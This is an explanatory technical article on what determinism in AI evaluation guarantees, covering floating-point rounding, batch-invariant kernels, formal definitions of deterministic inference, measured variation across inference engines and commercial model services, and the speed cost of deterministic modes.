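# Deterministic and reproducible AI evaluation: what determinism guarantees and what it does not

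## What does it mean for an AI evaluation to be deterministic?

An AI evaluation is a procedure that measures what an AI system does or judges the condition it is in, such as an arithmetic test for a chatbot or a check on whether an automated assistant may issue a refund. The procedure is deterministic if it returns the same output whenever its declared inputs and configuration are the same. Configuration means everything else that stays fixed between two runs, such as the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the number formats, the software versions and the hardware. Most everyday programs are deterministic, but programs that run large neural networks often are not, so developers who achieve determinism tend to advertise it.

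Advertisements for deterministic AI evaluation usually argue that the result deserves trust because the same input always gives the same output. Depending on who is speaking, "trust" may refer to accuracy, safety, resistance to tampering or verifiability. Whether any of these follows from determinism is a separate question. The premise itself is unclear because its meaning depends on what counts as the input.

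Whether an AI system is deterministic depends on what counts as its input. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives the example of an inference server, a machine that runs a trained model for many users at once. If a typical server receives exactly the same requests from all its users a second time, it will produce exactly the same answers, so it is deterministic if the input is everything it receives. But each answer also depends very slightly on how many other requests the server processes alongside it. A user who sends the same request tomorrow may therefore get a different answer, so the server is not deterministic if the input is only that user's request. A developer who calls a system deterministic without specifying the input could mean either.

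### How a language model produces text

A language model generates text one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary, which typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means the token is more likely to come next. A separate step, called decoding, then selects the next token.

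Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case in which a customer-support assistant has only four possible next tokens. The logits are 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a question and −1.0 for refusing. A standard formula turns each logit $z_i$ into a probability:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution. At $T = 1$ the four probabilities are about 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019.

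Greedy decoding takes the token with the highest logit, here the order lookup, and involves no chance. People also call it temperature 0, which the software has to treat as a special case because the formula would divide by zero. In random sampling, the program lays the four probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, draws a number in that range, and takes the token whose interval contains it. A draw of 0.70 falls past the order lookup's interval, which ends at 0.637, and selects escalation. At $T = 0.5$ the lookup's interval extends to 0.869, so the same draw selects the lookup.

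The draw comes from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but follows entirely from its starting state. The seed is the number that sets this state. With the same seed, and the same draws in the same order, the generator produces the same sequence of numbers.

However the program picks a token, it appends the token to the text, and the model computes new logits from the extended text. Changing one token therefore changes the input the model uses to compute every later token. In a chatbot this may only alter the wording, but in the support example it determines whether the customer's case goes to a human.

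Users cannot always choose how decoding works, so a tester who plans to set the temperature to 0 may find that the model doesn't allow it. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request to Claude Haiku 5.5, launched in October 2026, can fail with an error if it sets the temperature. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 already rejected any temperature other than the default.

### What a state evaluation takes in and returns

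"State evaluation", which is not a standard term, here means any procedure that takes a recorded state of a model, agent or system and returns a score or verdict.

For an agent (a language model that a program lets act through tools, in a loop), the state is larger than one might think. Hydari and Iqbal write it as

$$S_r = (G, C_r, M_r, \mathsf{Tools}_r, E_r)$$

where $r$ counts the rounds of the loop. $G$ is the user's goal and $C_r$ the conversation so far. $M_r$ is memory and retrieved documents, $\mathsf{Tools}_r$ the tools currently available, and $E_r$ the environment: files, databases, web pages, the clock. In the refund case $E_r$ includes the order database and the length of the support queue. The model itself reads only the part of all this that the program writes into its prompt.

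Some state evaluations apply a fixed rule, with no model or randomness involved, but their results can still vary if the rule uses an input missing from the record. Suppose a company's rule approves a refund if the amount is under 50 dollars and the order is less than 30 days old. If the rule reads today's date from the system clock, the same order can pass on Monday and fail on Tuesday. Determinism in a rule-based check therefore depends on the record containing every input, including the date, and staying frozen. A pointer to a live database meets neither condition, because it doesn't store the data itself and the data can change between runs.

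Other state evaluations use a language model as the evaluator. A program writes the recorded state into a prompt, asks the model for a score and reads the number from the reply. The same points about tokens, logits and decoding apply to this judge as well as to the system being evaluated. How the program composes the prompt also matters, because a timestamp in the heading would make each prompt different even when the recorded state is the same.

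Many evaluations combine deterministic marking with model answers that can vary between runs. In a typical mathematics benchmark, a model writes an answer and a simple rule compares it with the answer key. The marking is deterministic, but the score can still change because the model may write a different answer next time. A developer who calls such a test deterministic because of its marking rule is describing only the part that is easier to make deterministic.

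### Grades of determinism

Claims of determinism differ mainly in how much can change between two runs without changing the output. The table lists the guarantees from weakest to strongest, assuming that each also holds under the changes listed above it.

| Grade | What stays fixed | What may vary |
|---|---|---|
| Same run repeated (run-to-run determinism) | The program, the machine, the software versions, the seed, and all requests the server handles, including other users' | The time of the run and the moment at which parallel parts of the computation finish |
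| Same request under different server load (batch invariance) | The program, the type of hardware, the software versions, the request and its seed | How many other requests the server processes at the same time, and which |
| Same request on other hardware | The program, the weights, the number formats, the request and its seed | The processor |
| Same request in another implementation | The weights, the number formats, the request and its seed | The software that runs the model, including a new version of the same software |

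Actual guarantees rarely cover a whole row. Chip maker NVIDIA lets programmers choose among three settings for reductions, which are operations that combine many numbers into one, such as a sum. One setting guarantees nothing about reproducibility. The default guarantees the same bits for the same input and launch settings on the same GPU (the type of processor that runs most large models), and the strictest guarantees the same bits even on different GPUs. But the strictest setting covers only reductions, and a language model also performs many other operations. Nor does it guarantee that the surrounding program will pass the same numbers to the reduction when the server gets busy.

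vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, offers batch invariance as an option. vLLM's *Reproducibility* page says that reproducibility is off by default, for the sake of speed, and that even with the option on it holds only for the same hardware and the same version of vLLM. The developers of PyTorch, the library underneath much of this software, are more cautious still. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) gives no guarantee of complete reproducibility across releases or platforms, and warns that CPU and GPU results may differ even with identical seeds.

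Two implementations can be made to agree, but the agreement is fragile. The vLLM developers worked with the developers of the training library TorchTitan to make one program for training a model and another for running it match bit for bit. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* says that any slight change to either program's model code will break the match.

The software used to run a model can change its benchmark score even when everything else is equal. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five models on four benchmarks, using five inference engines (programs such as vLLM that run a trained model) and a reference library. They kept the weights, greedy decoding and GPU the same, and sent one request at a time so that server load could not affect the results. The largest gap was for a small DeepSeek reasoning model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics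 problems. It scored 78.47% with the reference library and 61.87% with the Ollama engine, a difference of 16.6 percentage points, and the two setups gave different answers to more than 360 of the 1,319 questions.

Neither score changed across twelve seeds. Somebody who tested only with Ollama would have seen a stable 61.87% and might have called the evaluation deterministic, which would be correct in the run-to-run sense. Pape and colleagues trace differences like the one between these two scores partly to numerical drift and partly to default settings that a careful user could correct. But the user would have to know that the settings differ, and could not learn this from a stable score.

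### A formal definition

*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, Duke University, 2026) defines deterministic inference for a whole serving system. The definition fixes a configuration $W$, which consists of the weights, the number formats and every aspect of the platform and software that can affect a value. Each time the system emits a token for a request, it produces a record $(\ell, y)$, where $\ell$ is the exact bit pattern of the logits and $y$ is the token. An execution $T$ is a finite stretch of the server's work, with many requests mixed together. The view $\text{view}_r(T)$ is the ordered list of records in $T$ that belong to request $r$, without any information about other requests or scheduling.

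The system is deterministic if, for any two executions $T_1$ and $T_2$ under the same $W$ and any two newly admitted requests $r_1$ and $r_2$ in them,

$$r_1.\text{prompt} = r_2.\text{prompt} \;\text{ and }\; r_1.\text{sampler}_0 = r_2.\text{sampler}_0$$

together imply

$$\text{view}_{r_1}(T_1) \preceq \text{view}_{r_2}(T_2) \;\text{ or }\; \text{view}_{r_2}(T_2) \preceq \text{view}_{r_1}(T_1).$$

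The symbol $\preceq$ means "is a prefix of", and $\text{sampler}_0$ is the initial state of whatever picks the tokens, including its random number generator. Two requests with the same configuration, prompt and initial sampler state must get identical logits and tokens at every position both reach. The definition uses a prefix because one execution may stop early. If one request has produced 40 tokens and the other 100, the logits and tokens must match at the first 40 positions, and the remaining 60 have nothing to be compared with.

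This belongs to the "different server load" grade in the table and is stricter than batch invariance alone. Every bit of the output must stay the same regardless of which other requests and stored intermediate results the server already holds when a request arrives, and regardless of how it splits a long prompt into pieces. The deterministic modes of two production engines failed some of the Duke group's tests of this requirement.

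Requiring equal logits, not just equal tokens, catches differences that don't yet appear in the text. Suppose that in the refund example the first run computes a logit of 2.5 and the second computes 2.4999. Greedy decoding picks the order lookup both times, so the text is identical even though the computations differ. The difference would show in the text only later, at a position where two tokens were nearly tied.

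The definition deliberately leaves out a great deal, including whether a system ever finishes a request and whether its output is correct. Qin and colleagues give the example of an engine that satisfies the definition by returning all-zero logits and token number zero for every prompt, even though this output is wrong.

The guarantee holds for a fixed configuration $W$, but customers of a commercial service usually can't see the configuration, let alone fix it. If the provider moves to new processors overnight, the outputs may change even though the system still meets the definition. Hydari and Iqbal note that, for this reason, some commercial services accept a seed but promise determinism only as a best effort. Published research also tends to omit configuration details. Pape and colleagues analysed about 35,000 machine-learning papers and found that researchers rarely report which software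 ran the model.

### Why random sampling can be deterministic

It may seem odd that a system which samples at random could meet this definition. It can, because the definition counts the sampler's state as part of the input. Let $c_n$ be the text before position $n$ and $R_n$ the state of the random number generator. The model computes the logits from the text, and the sampler computes the token and its own next state from the logits and its current state:

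$$\ell_n = F(W, c_n), \qquad (y_n, R_{n+1}) = D(\ell_n, R_n).$$

Two requests that start with the same $c_1$ and $R_1$ get the same logits, so they get the same token and the same next generator state. Appending that token to the same text gives both requests the same $c_2$, and the same reasoning applies at every later position. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* page has a working example of this, with the temperature at 0.7 and the seed at 42.

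The argument depends on two conditions that a seed doesn't guarantee. First, $F$ must return equal logits for equal text. If the logits shift slightly, a draw very close to the boundary at 0.637 can select a different action. Second, each request must have its own generator state, because with a shared generator every draw for one request would advance the state used for the others.

Determinism and greedy decoding are separate properties. A system can sample at temperature 0.7 and still repeat its outputs exactly, while greedy decoding on a busy server can produce different outputs for the same input.

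The definition applies to state evaluation with little change. For a language model judge, the prompt has to include the recorded state, written out the same way each time. For a fixed rule, the recorded state replaces the prompt and there is no sampler, so the only remaining concerns are the version of the rule and the completeness of the record.

### Identical bits, close numbers and the same finding

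Everything so far concerns bitwise reproducibility, which requires results to agree in every bit. In much of numerical computing, people accept two results $a$ and $b$ as the same if $|a - b| \le \varepsilon$ for some small tolerance $\varepsilon$, because computers round intermediate results and the order of the steps affects the last digits. Intel's *Numerical Reproducibility*, documentation for a mathematics library, treats slightly different results as normal and bitwise agreement as a special mode available under certain conditions.

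A tolerance works less well for language models than for an engineer computing the load on a beam, because decoding turns close numbers into a choice between distinct tokens. Pape and colleagues note that a typical error of 0.1 in a token's log-probability changes its probability by about 10% ($e^{0.1} \approx 1.1$), enough to flip a greedy choice. Most engines stayed within 0.01 of the reference for as long as their texts matched it, but many of the texts still diverged. A tolerance on the final score is easier to defend, provided the developer states it in advance. Even then, scores of 79.9 and 80.1 may agree within tolerance but fall on opposite sides of a pass mark.

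Reproducing a scientific finding requires only that the conclusion hold, which it often does even when no individual output matches. In 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark, Pape and colleagues found that the five models ranked in the same order as they did with the reference library. The exception was on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. A small Qwen model beat the DeepSeek model by 35.86% to 33.33% with the reference library but lost to it by 35.35% to 35.86% with an engine called LMDeploy. LMDeploy gave each model the same score on all twelve seeds, so re-running the test with that engine to check the ranking would have produced the reversed order every time.

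## Why can the same prompt produce different outputs?

A language model can answer the same prompt differently because of random sampling. Outputs also vary under greedy decoding, which involves no random sampling, so the computation itself must differ between runs. The difference usually starts in the last digits of a sum, which depend on the order in which the processor adds the numbers.

### Rounding and the order of addition

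Computers store most non-whole numbers in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and a separate exponent for the scale. This lets a small number of bits represent both very large and very small numbers, but the processor has to round any result that needs more digits than the format has.

Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. It adds 4 to 1230, gets 1234 and rounds this to 1230. Adding another 4 gives 1234 again, which again becomes 1230, so both fours have vanished. If the machine adds the two fours first, it gets 8, and 1230 plus 8 is 1238, which rounds to 1240:

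$$(1230 + 4) + 4 = 1230, \qquad 1230 + (4 + 4) = 1240.$$

Floating-point addition, unlike exact addition, is not associative. The way the numbers are grouped can change the sum, because the computer rounds intermediate results to a limited number of digits. In a demonstration by Thinking Machines, a program took four numbers from 0.0000000001 to 1, together with their negatives, and added all eight in 10,000 random orders. The exact sum is zero, but the program got 102 different results, all close to zero.

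A machine that always adds in the same order makes the same rounding errors every time, so rounding alone does not make a program nondeterministic. An explanation based on rounding must also show why the order would change between two runs of the same prompt.

### Thread order or batch size?

The common explanation is that a GPU runs many cores at once and they finish in an unpredictable order. For example, 100 cores might each add one number to a shared total as soon as they are ready, using an operation called an atomic add. The hardware guarantees that every number is added, but not in which order. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, wrote that he, like many others, had believed this explanation until he read the Thinking Machines post.

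In that post, from September 2025, Horace He objects that language models rarely add numbers this way. The forward pass, which turns text into logits, typically contains no atomic adds. A kernel can sum numbers in an order that doesn't depend on which core finishes first. If it has 500 lists to sum, each core can take whole lists and sum each one in order. If it has a single list of 100 numbers, it can split the list into five groups of 20, sum the groups in parallel and then combine the five subtotals in a fixed order.

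He also gives a test that anyone with a GPU can run. A short program multiplies the same two 2,048 by 2,048 matrices a thousand times and compares the products. Each multiplication involves millions of rounded sums spread over many cores, so if thread timing mattered, some products should differ, but they are all identical to the last bit. The thread-order explanation holds for some other operations, including one used in training language models, where a common way of avoiding atomic adds requires 40% more arithmetic.

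Horace He attributes the differences to batch size. An inference server processes requests in batches because this is faster than processing them separately. Many kernels divide their work differently depending on the batch size. A large batch gives every core enough work, so each can compute whole sums alone. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores.

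On the three-digit machine, a single core that adds 1230, 4 and 4 in turn gets 1230. If one core holds 1230 while another adds the two fours, the combined result is 1240. Both methods are repeatable, but they give different results.

Horace He shows the same effect on a real GPU by multiplying one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then together with 2,047 other rows. Mathematically, the other rows should not affect the first row's result, but the two results differ by up to 1,669.25. The gap is the same every time on the same hardware and software. It is much larger than one would expect in a language model because the numbers run from −1000 to 1000 and largely cancel in the sums. The number of rows processed together, called the batch size, depends on server load. Processors other than GPUs have the same problem.

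Pape and colleagues got stable scores when they sent one request at a time, even though thread timing would still have been unpredictable. This also fits the batch-size explanation.

The variation appears when several requests arrive at once. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, ran Google's open model Gemma 4 31B on one server and sent it 70 prompts, five times each, from eight concurrent senders. The output varied on 58 of the 70 prompts with ordinary kernels, and on none with kernels whose order of addition does not depend on the batch. Suzuki works for a company that sells a deterministic system for checking documents, but the setting is public and others can repeat the comparison. A fixed order of addition would also have removed any effect of thread timing, so this result could not settle the dispute without He's matrix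 test.

### Prompt chunks, stored values and experts

Like batch size, prompt chunking and caching can change the order in which a server adds numbers. A server may read a long prompt in chunks so that other requests don't have to wait for it to finish. It also keeps a KV cache, which stores intermediate values for earlier tokens so that the server doesn't have to compute them again. Both affect the long sums in attention, the step in which a model combines information from all earlier tokens.

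Suppose a kernel adds values for 128 tokens in blocks of 32. With an empty cache, it uses four full blocks. If 80 of the tokens are already cached and the kernel handles them separately from the 48 new ones, the cached tokens take two full blocks and one of 16, and the new tokens take one full block and one of 16. The kernel now uses five blocks and groups the numbers differently, so the last digit of the result may change.

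Qin and colleagues measured how often such changes affect the logits. They ran the same text through vLLM at its default settings in two ways and counted how many pairs of results matched bit for bit.

| What changed between the two computations | Llama 3.1 8B: pairs that matched | Gemma 3 4B: pairs that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Size and order of the batch | 177 of 296 | 70 of 296 |
| How the server split the prompt | 49 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
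| Generating tokens one by one, or reading the same tokens back together | 53 of 384 | 5 of 384 |
| Taking part of the prompt from the cache | 3 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The results for SGLang, another widely used engine, were similar, except that it handled changes in chunking better on Gemma. A mismatch here means only that at least one bit of one logit differed, and most such differences would not change the text. But the last two rows matter for anyone who wants to repeat a long conversation. If the server has dropped the conversation from its cache since the first run, it has to recompute values it had stored, and they may come out slightly different.

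How a server splits prompts can depend on load. Suzuki lowered the number of tokens the Gemma server could process in one step from 16,600 to 4,096. The outputs did not change when the server handled one document check at a time, but with eight at once, they changed on 122 of 776 checks in one run and 114 in another. The prompts had to share the lower token limit, and how they were split depended on which prompts were being processed together. These runs used the batch-invariant kernels.

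Mixture-of-experts models have an additional source of variation. They contain many sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. Hydari and Iqbal stress that routing is deterministic, so the same token in the same batch goes to the same experts. However, some models limit how many tokens an expert may take from one batch, so other users' tokens can fill an expert and make it unavailable. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) note in *DiFR*, a paper on checking whether a provider ran a model correctly, that the experts available to a token can therefore depend on which other requests the server is processing.

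This would be a bigger change than a rounding error, since a different part of the model processes the token. It is unclear how often this happens in commercial services, because neither paper measures it and providers rarely say how their routing works.

### How a rounding difference changes the text

Under greedy decoding, a rounding difference changes the text only if the top two tokens are nearly tied. Suppose escalation in the refund example had a logit of 2.499 instead of 1.35, just behind the order lookup's 2.5. An error of 0.002 could then put escalation ahead. Every later token depends on the text before it, so the two outputs can become completely different from that point on, even if no later rounding difference changes which token is chosen.

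Long outputs give these near-ties more opportunities. If each token has a probability $p$ of flipping, and flips are independent, the probability of at least one flip in $n$ tokens is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

If each token has a $p = 0.0001$ (0.01%) chance of differing between two runs, the chance that the texts diverge within $n = 1{,}000$ tokens is $1 - 0.9999^{1000} \approx 0.095$, or 9.5%. For 10,000 tokens, which a model that reasons at length can easily produce, it is 63%.

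Thinking Machines tested this by asking Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with greedy decoding and 1,000 tokens per answer. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's birth date, May 11, 1918. They first differed at the 103rd token, where 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City, which may be why the model gave them similar probabilities. The other differences appeared later in the answers.

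The test results also don't fit a constant flip rate. Before the first split, the model had generated 102 tokens in each of 1,000 answers, or 102,000 tokens. A flip chance of 0.01% per token would have produced about ten divergences by then, but there were none. Then 0.8% of the answers diverged at a single position. Flips are concentrated at near-ties, so the risk depends heavily on the prompt, and the 9.5% figure is only a rough guide to how small chances accumulate.

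When the testers switched to batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical. Qwen3-235B is a mixture-of-experts model, so at least on this server, routing added no variation of its own once rounding no longer depended on batch size.

Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, propose a way to put a number on this leftover variation. For a server under conditions $I$, such as a given load and type of GPU, they define $T_n(I)$ as the temperature at which an ideal system without numerical noise would vary as much as the real server does at temperature 0. The background temperature is the average over conditions:

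$$T_{\mathrm{bg}} = \mathbb{E}_I[T_n(I)].$$

No ideal system is available, so a small open model serves as the reference. In a pilot on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, the reference model first answered 200 questions 32 times each at many temperatures. The pilot measured how often its answers matched exactly, which they always did at temperature 0. The estimate for GPT-4.1 nano is the temperature at which the reference model's answers vary as much as GPT-4.1 nano's.

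A single number like this makes services easy to compare, but sampling and rounding affect outputs differently. At a temperature of 0.5, sampling would make the refund assistant choose something other than the order lookup 13% of the time, although the lookup is much more likely than any alternative. Rounding errors would practically never change that choice, because they matter only at near-ties. A reference model with more or fewer near-ties than the commercial one would therefore give a different estimate.

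### Changes of hardware, software and service

Hardware can also cause differences, and these persist, whereas load changes from minute to minute. Suzuki ran the same document-checking pipeline on two types of NVIDIA GPU, an RTX PRO 6000 and an H100, with the same software and settings. Of 776 verdicts on whether a document met a requirement, 34 changed. The part of the pipeline that prepares the prompts also gave slightly different results on the H100, but 30 verdicts changed even among the 650 cases with identical prompts.

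Eleven days later, a second H100 machine reproduced every result from the first. Results were therefore consistent within each type of GPU. Karvonen and colleagues point out that real services often mix GPU types and software setups, so a user's requests may run on different configurations.

Providers' mistakes can also change a model's outputs. Karvonen and colleagues recount a bug in Anthropic's service that kept the model from choosing the most likely tokens and went undetected for weeks. Some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply, and some got code with obvious syntax errors. They also cite a comparison of companies that all nominally run Kimi K2, an open model from Moonshot AI. Some companies' versions were only 61 to 72% similar to a reference version on rough statistics of how the model called tools.

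### What users of commercial services see

In October 2026 Suzuki measured how much commercial services vary. The test covered fourteen deployments, each a particular model on a particular service. Each prompt contained one requirement and public documents about a blood glucose meter, and the model had to answer "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine" and quote its evidence. Suzuki sent 70 prompts five times a day for two days, and requested temperature 0 and a fixed seed wherever the service accepted them.

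None of the fourteen deployments reproduced its output exactly for every prompt, and twelve changed at least one verdict. One requirement was a study with at least two meters and ten measurements per glucose level on each meter. Claude Opus 5.5 received the same documents five times on the same day and answered "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times.

The table gives a selection of Suzuki's results from the first day.

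| Model and service | Request for temperature 0 | Prompts with a changed verdict (of 70) | Prompts with any changed output (of 70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini API | Ignored | 0 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Amazon Bedrock | Accepted | 0 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude API | Accepted | 4 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI API | Rejected | 6 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude API | Rejected | 11 | 70 |
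| GPT-6 Luna, Azure OpenAI | Rejected | 18 | 70 |

Ordinary random sampling, rather than rounding error, could explain most of the variation in twelve of the deployments. Eight rejected temperature 0 and ran at their default settings, and four from Google accepted the request but, according to Google's documentation, ignored it. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at temperature 0, and it varied far more through Anthropic's own service than through Amazon's. The model version and settings were the same, so the difference must lie in how the two companies serve the model, although an outside tester can't tell where. Five runs would also often miss a change that occurs, on average, in one run out of five.

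Testers may not know that their temperature setting has no effect. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that in June and July 2026 the services for GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 rejected the parameter, which produces an error that testers can see. But *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) describes a request to GPT-5.5 sent through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, with the temperature set to 1.5, a value OpenAI doesn't support for this model. The request succeeded, and the setting had no effect. A tester who had set the temperature to 0 in the same way would have had no reason to suspect that the setting was ignored.

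Many current models also write hidden reasoning before they answer, and each additional token is another point where two runs can diverge. But when Suzuki turned reasoning down to the lowest setting on the eight deployments that allowed it, the number of prompts with a changed verdict rose on seven of them. For GPT-6 Luna through OpenAI's own service, it rose from 14 to 42. Less reasoning may leave a model less certain of its answer, making more of its choices close ones, but Suzuki did not test this.

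Caching can make the same prompt produce different outputs, and a user would struggle to find this cause. Suzuki compared pairs of same-day runs on Gemini 3.6 Flash, for which Google's service reports whether it took part of the prompt from its cache. The outputs differed in 0.2% of pairs when neither run had used the cache and in 99.8% when exactly one had. The verdicts stayed the same throughout, and GPT-6 Astra showed no such pattern. However, a test that never checked the cache would have made Gemini look either almost perfectly repeatable or almost never repeatable.

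Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdict on each prompt in all five runs within a day. But between the first day and the second, the verdict changed on one prompt sent through one Google service and on two sent through another, even though the model's identifier stayed the same. Google may have updated something or moved the requests to other hardware, and outside users can't tell which.

### Variation in agents

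In an agent, a program reads the model's output as an instruction, so a different token can change what the agent does. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of an agent that writes a database query. The agent requests records whose status is "active" in one run and "active" or "pending" in another. The queries differ by a few tokens but return different data, which then go into the next prompt.

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports how often agents take different actions on the same task. Four models each answered 20 questions five times at a nominal temperature of 0. Llama 3.1 70B averaged 2.3 different sequences of actions per question and GPT-5 averaged 1.4. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro both averaged 1.0, meaning that each took the same actions in all five runs of a question. The GPT-5 figure is hard to interpret because it rose only to 1.6 at a temperature of 0.7,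 as one would expect if the service ignored the setting.

Even a model whose logits never changed by a bit would not make an agent repeatable, because the agent also depends on the world around it. Hydari and Iqbal write the result of an action as

$$O_r = \mathcal{E}(A_r; E_r),$$

where $A_r$ is the action, $O_r$ is what the agent observes and $E_r$ is the environment, as before. The same action gives a different observation if the environment has changed. In the refund case, the agent may look up the same order on two days and find that a payment has cleared in between. If it searches the web for the shop's refund policy, the page may have a new paragraph, or the search engine may put a different page first. The time and date change in any case.

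The program around the model adds further variation. A lookup that normally takes a second may time out, and the program might then try again, use a different tool or put an error message into the prompt. Its memory may retrieve a different note from an earlier conversation, or a tool may be unavailable. A fixed seed controls none of these. Anyone who wants to repeat an agent's run has to record what every tool returned and feed those results back to the agent. Otherwise the model will receive a different prompt and may correctly give a different answer.

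## How can inference be made reproducible to the last bit, and at what cost?

A server returns bit-identical outputs for identical requests if it always adds the same numbers in the same order. Ordinary servers change the order with the load to keep their processors busy, so fixing the order usually slows them down. Engineers can write kernels that never change the order, or they can let it vary and correct the output afterwards. Getting identical bits across different types of GPU also requires restrictions on the arithmetic.

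### Batch-invariant kernels

Many operations in a language model handle each number separately, so the batch size does not affect them. The operations that add long lists of numbers are normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention. Thinking Machines rewrote the kernels for all three so that the order of addition for one request no longer depends on the rest of the batch.

Normalisation rescales the numbers that represent a token, using the average of their squares. The batch-invariant kernel gives each token to a single core, which does all the additions for that token. Each core handles several tokens in turn when the batch is large. If there are fewer tokens than cores, the kernel leaves some cores idle instead of splitting the sums among them, but this matters little because a small batch finishes quickly.

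In matrix multiplication, every number in the product is a long sum. A kernel divides the product into rectangular tiles and assigns each tile to a core, which computes its sums from start to finish. A 1,024 by 1,024 product has only 64 tiles of 128 by 128, too few to keep all the cores of a large GPU busy. In that case, an ordinary kernel would split each sum among several cores. For very small batches, it may also switch to another hardware instruction, which adds in a different order. The Thinking Machines kernel uses the same tiles and the same instruction for every batch, and runs about 20% slower than NVIDIA's standard library.

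Attention is harder to make reproducible because its sums run over all earlier tokens. When a model generates one token at a time from a long text, there may be too few separate sums to occupy the GPU, so the kernel has to split them. To keep the results identical, it must always split them at the same points.

Suppose the sum for token 1,000 covers 1,000 stored values. A kernel that always makes four splits gives 250 values to each of four cores. But the server may process tokens 1,000 to 1,200 together, perhaps because it is reprocessing a conversation dropped from its cache. The kernel then splits 1,200 values into four groups of 300. The sum for token 1,000 now consists of groups of 300, 300, 300 and 100, so its last digit may change.

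The solution is to keep the split size constant and let the number of splits vary. With a size of 256, the sum for token 1,000 always consists of three groups of 256 and one of 232, no matter how many other tokens the server processes at the same time. The kernel also has to treat cached and new values as one continuous list, so the Thinking Machines version writes the new values into the KV cache before it starts adding.

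The server's request scheduler also has to respect these splits. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives an example with two 6,000-token prompts, a limit of 8,192 tokens per step and a split size of 2,048. By default, SGLang fills the step with the whole first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second, which cuts the second prompt's second split after 144 tokens. The position of this cut depends on the length of the first prompt, which may come from another user. In deterministic mode, SGLang stops after 2,048 tokens of the second prompt and leaves the rest for the next step.

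Random sampling also needs a method that doesn't depend on the batch. SGLang uses the request's seed to compute a pseudorandom number for each candidate token, adds it to the token's logit and picks the token with the highest total. If the added numbers have the right distribution, this chooses each token with the same probability as ordinary sampling. According to SGLang's documentation page *deterministic inference*, a request's seed takes effect even when deterministic mode is off, though the logits may then vary with the load.

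### How much slower is deterministic mode?

Thinking Machines measured the slowdown by sending 1,000 requests, each with an answer of about 100 tokens, to Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on one GPU. The vLLM engine took 26 seconds with its default settings and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. A better attention kernel reduced the deterministic time to 42 seconds.

Later accounts have misreported these results. The increase from 26 to 42 seconds is 61.5% more time, or about 38% fewer tokens per second. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, gives 61.5% as the loss of throughput, which would mean the job took about 68 seconds. Hatta also says the test with 1,000 identical answers used Qwen3-8B. It used Qwen3-235B, a model about thirty times larger, for which the slowdown may be different.

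LMSYS, the organisation behind SGLang, reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for SGLang's deterministic mode. LMSYS timed batches of 256 requests to Qwen3-8B, using three attention kernels and prompts and answers of three lengths.

| Attention kernel | Extra time, 1,024 tokens in and out | Extra time, 4,096 in and out | Extra time, 8,192 in and out |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashInfer | 42.6% | 46.0% | 24.4% |
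| FlashAttention 3 | 27.2% | 30.2% | 35.7% |
| Triton | 55.1% | 44.6% | 44.8% |

The 34.35% is the average of the first two rows and leaves out Triton, the slowest. LMSYS compares it with the 61.5% from Thinking Machines, but the engine and workload were different, so better kernels may not explain the whole gap. A feature that launches many kernels with a single command made SGLang's deterministic mode about 2.8 times faster. LMSYS still called the mode significantly slower than normal and recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducing results.

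In September 2025, SGLang's deterministic mode did not yet support mixture-of-experts models or models split across more than two GPUs. Two GPUs are an easy case because combining their results means adding two numbers, and $a + b$ equals $b + a$ even in floating-point arithmetic. With four GPUs, the program can group the partial results in different ways, which can change the sum, so it also needs a fixed order for adding results from different GPUs.

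### Correcting the output afterwards

Batch-invariant kernels slow down every request in a batch, even if only one of them needs a reproducible answer. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured this with SGLang in *LLM-42*. With ten ordinary requests in progress, the server generated 845 tokens per second, and with eleven it generated 931. When the eleventh request required determinism, the whole batch had to use the batch-invariant kernels, and the rate fell to about 415.

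Gond and colleagues also object that these kernels give up the flexibility that makes GPUs fast, and that developers have to maintain a second set of kernels just for determinism. For one matrix multiplication from Llama 3.1 8B, the Thinking Machines kernel peaked at 194 trillion operations per second, against 527 trillion for NVIDIA's library. That is a 63% loss of speed, compared with the 20% that Thinking Machines reported. The loss depends on the GPU and the size of the matrices, and Thinking Machines said its kernel was not optimised.

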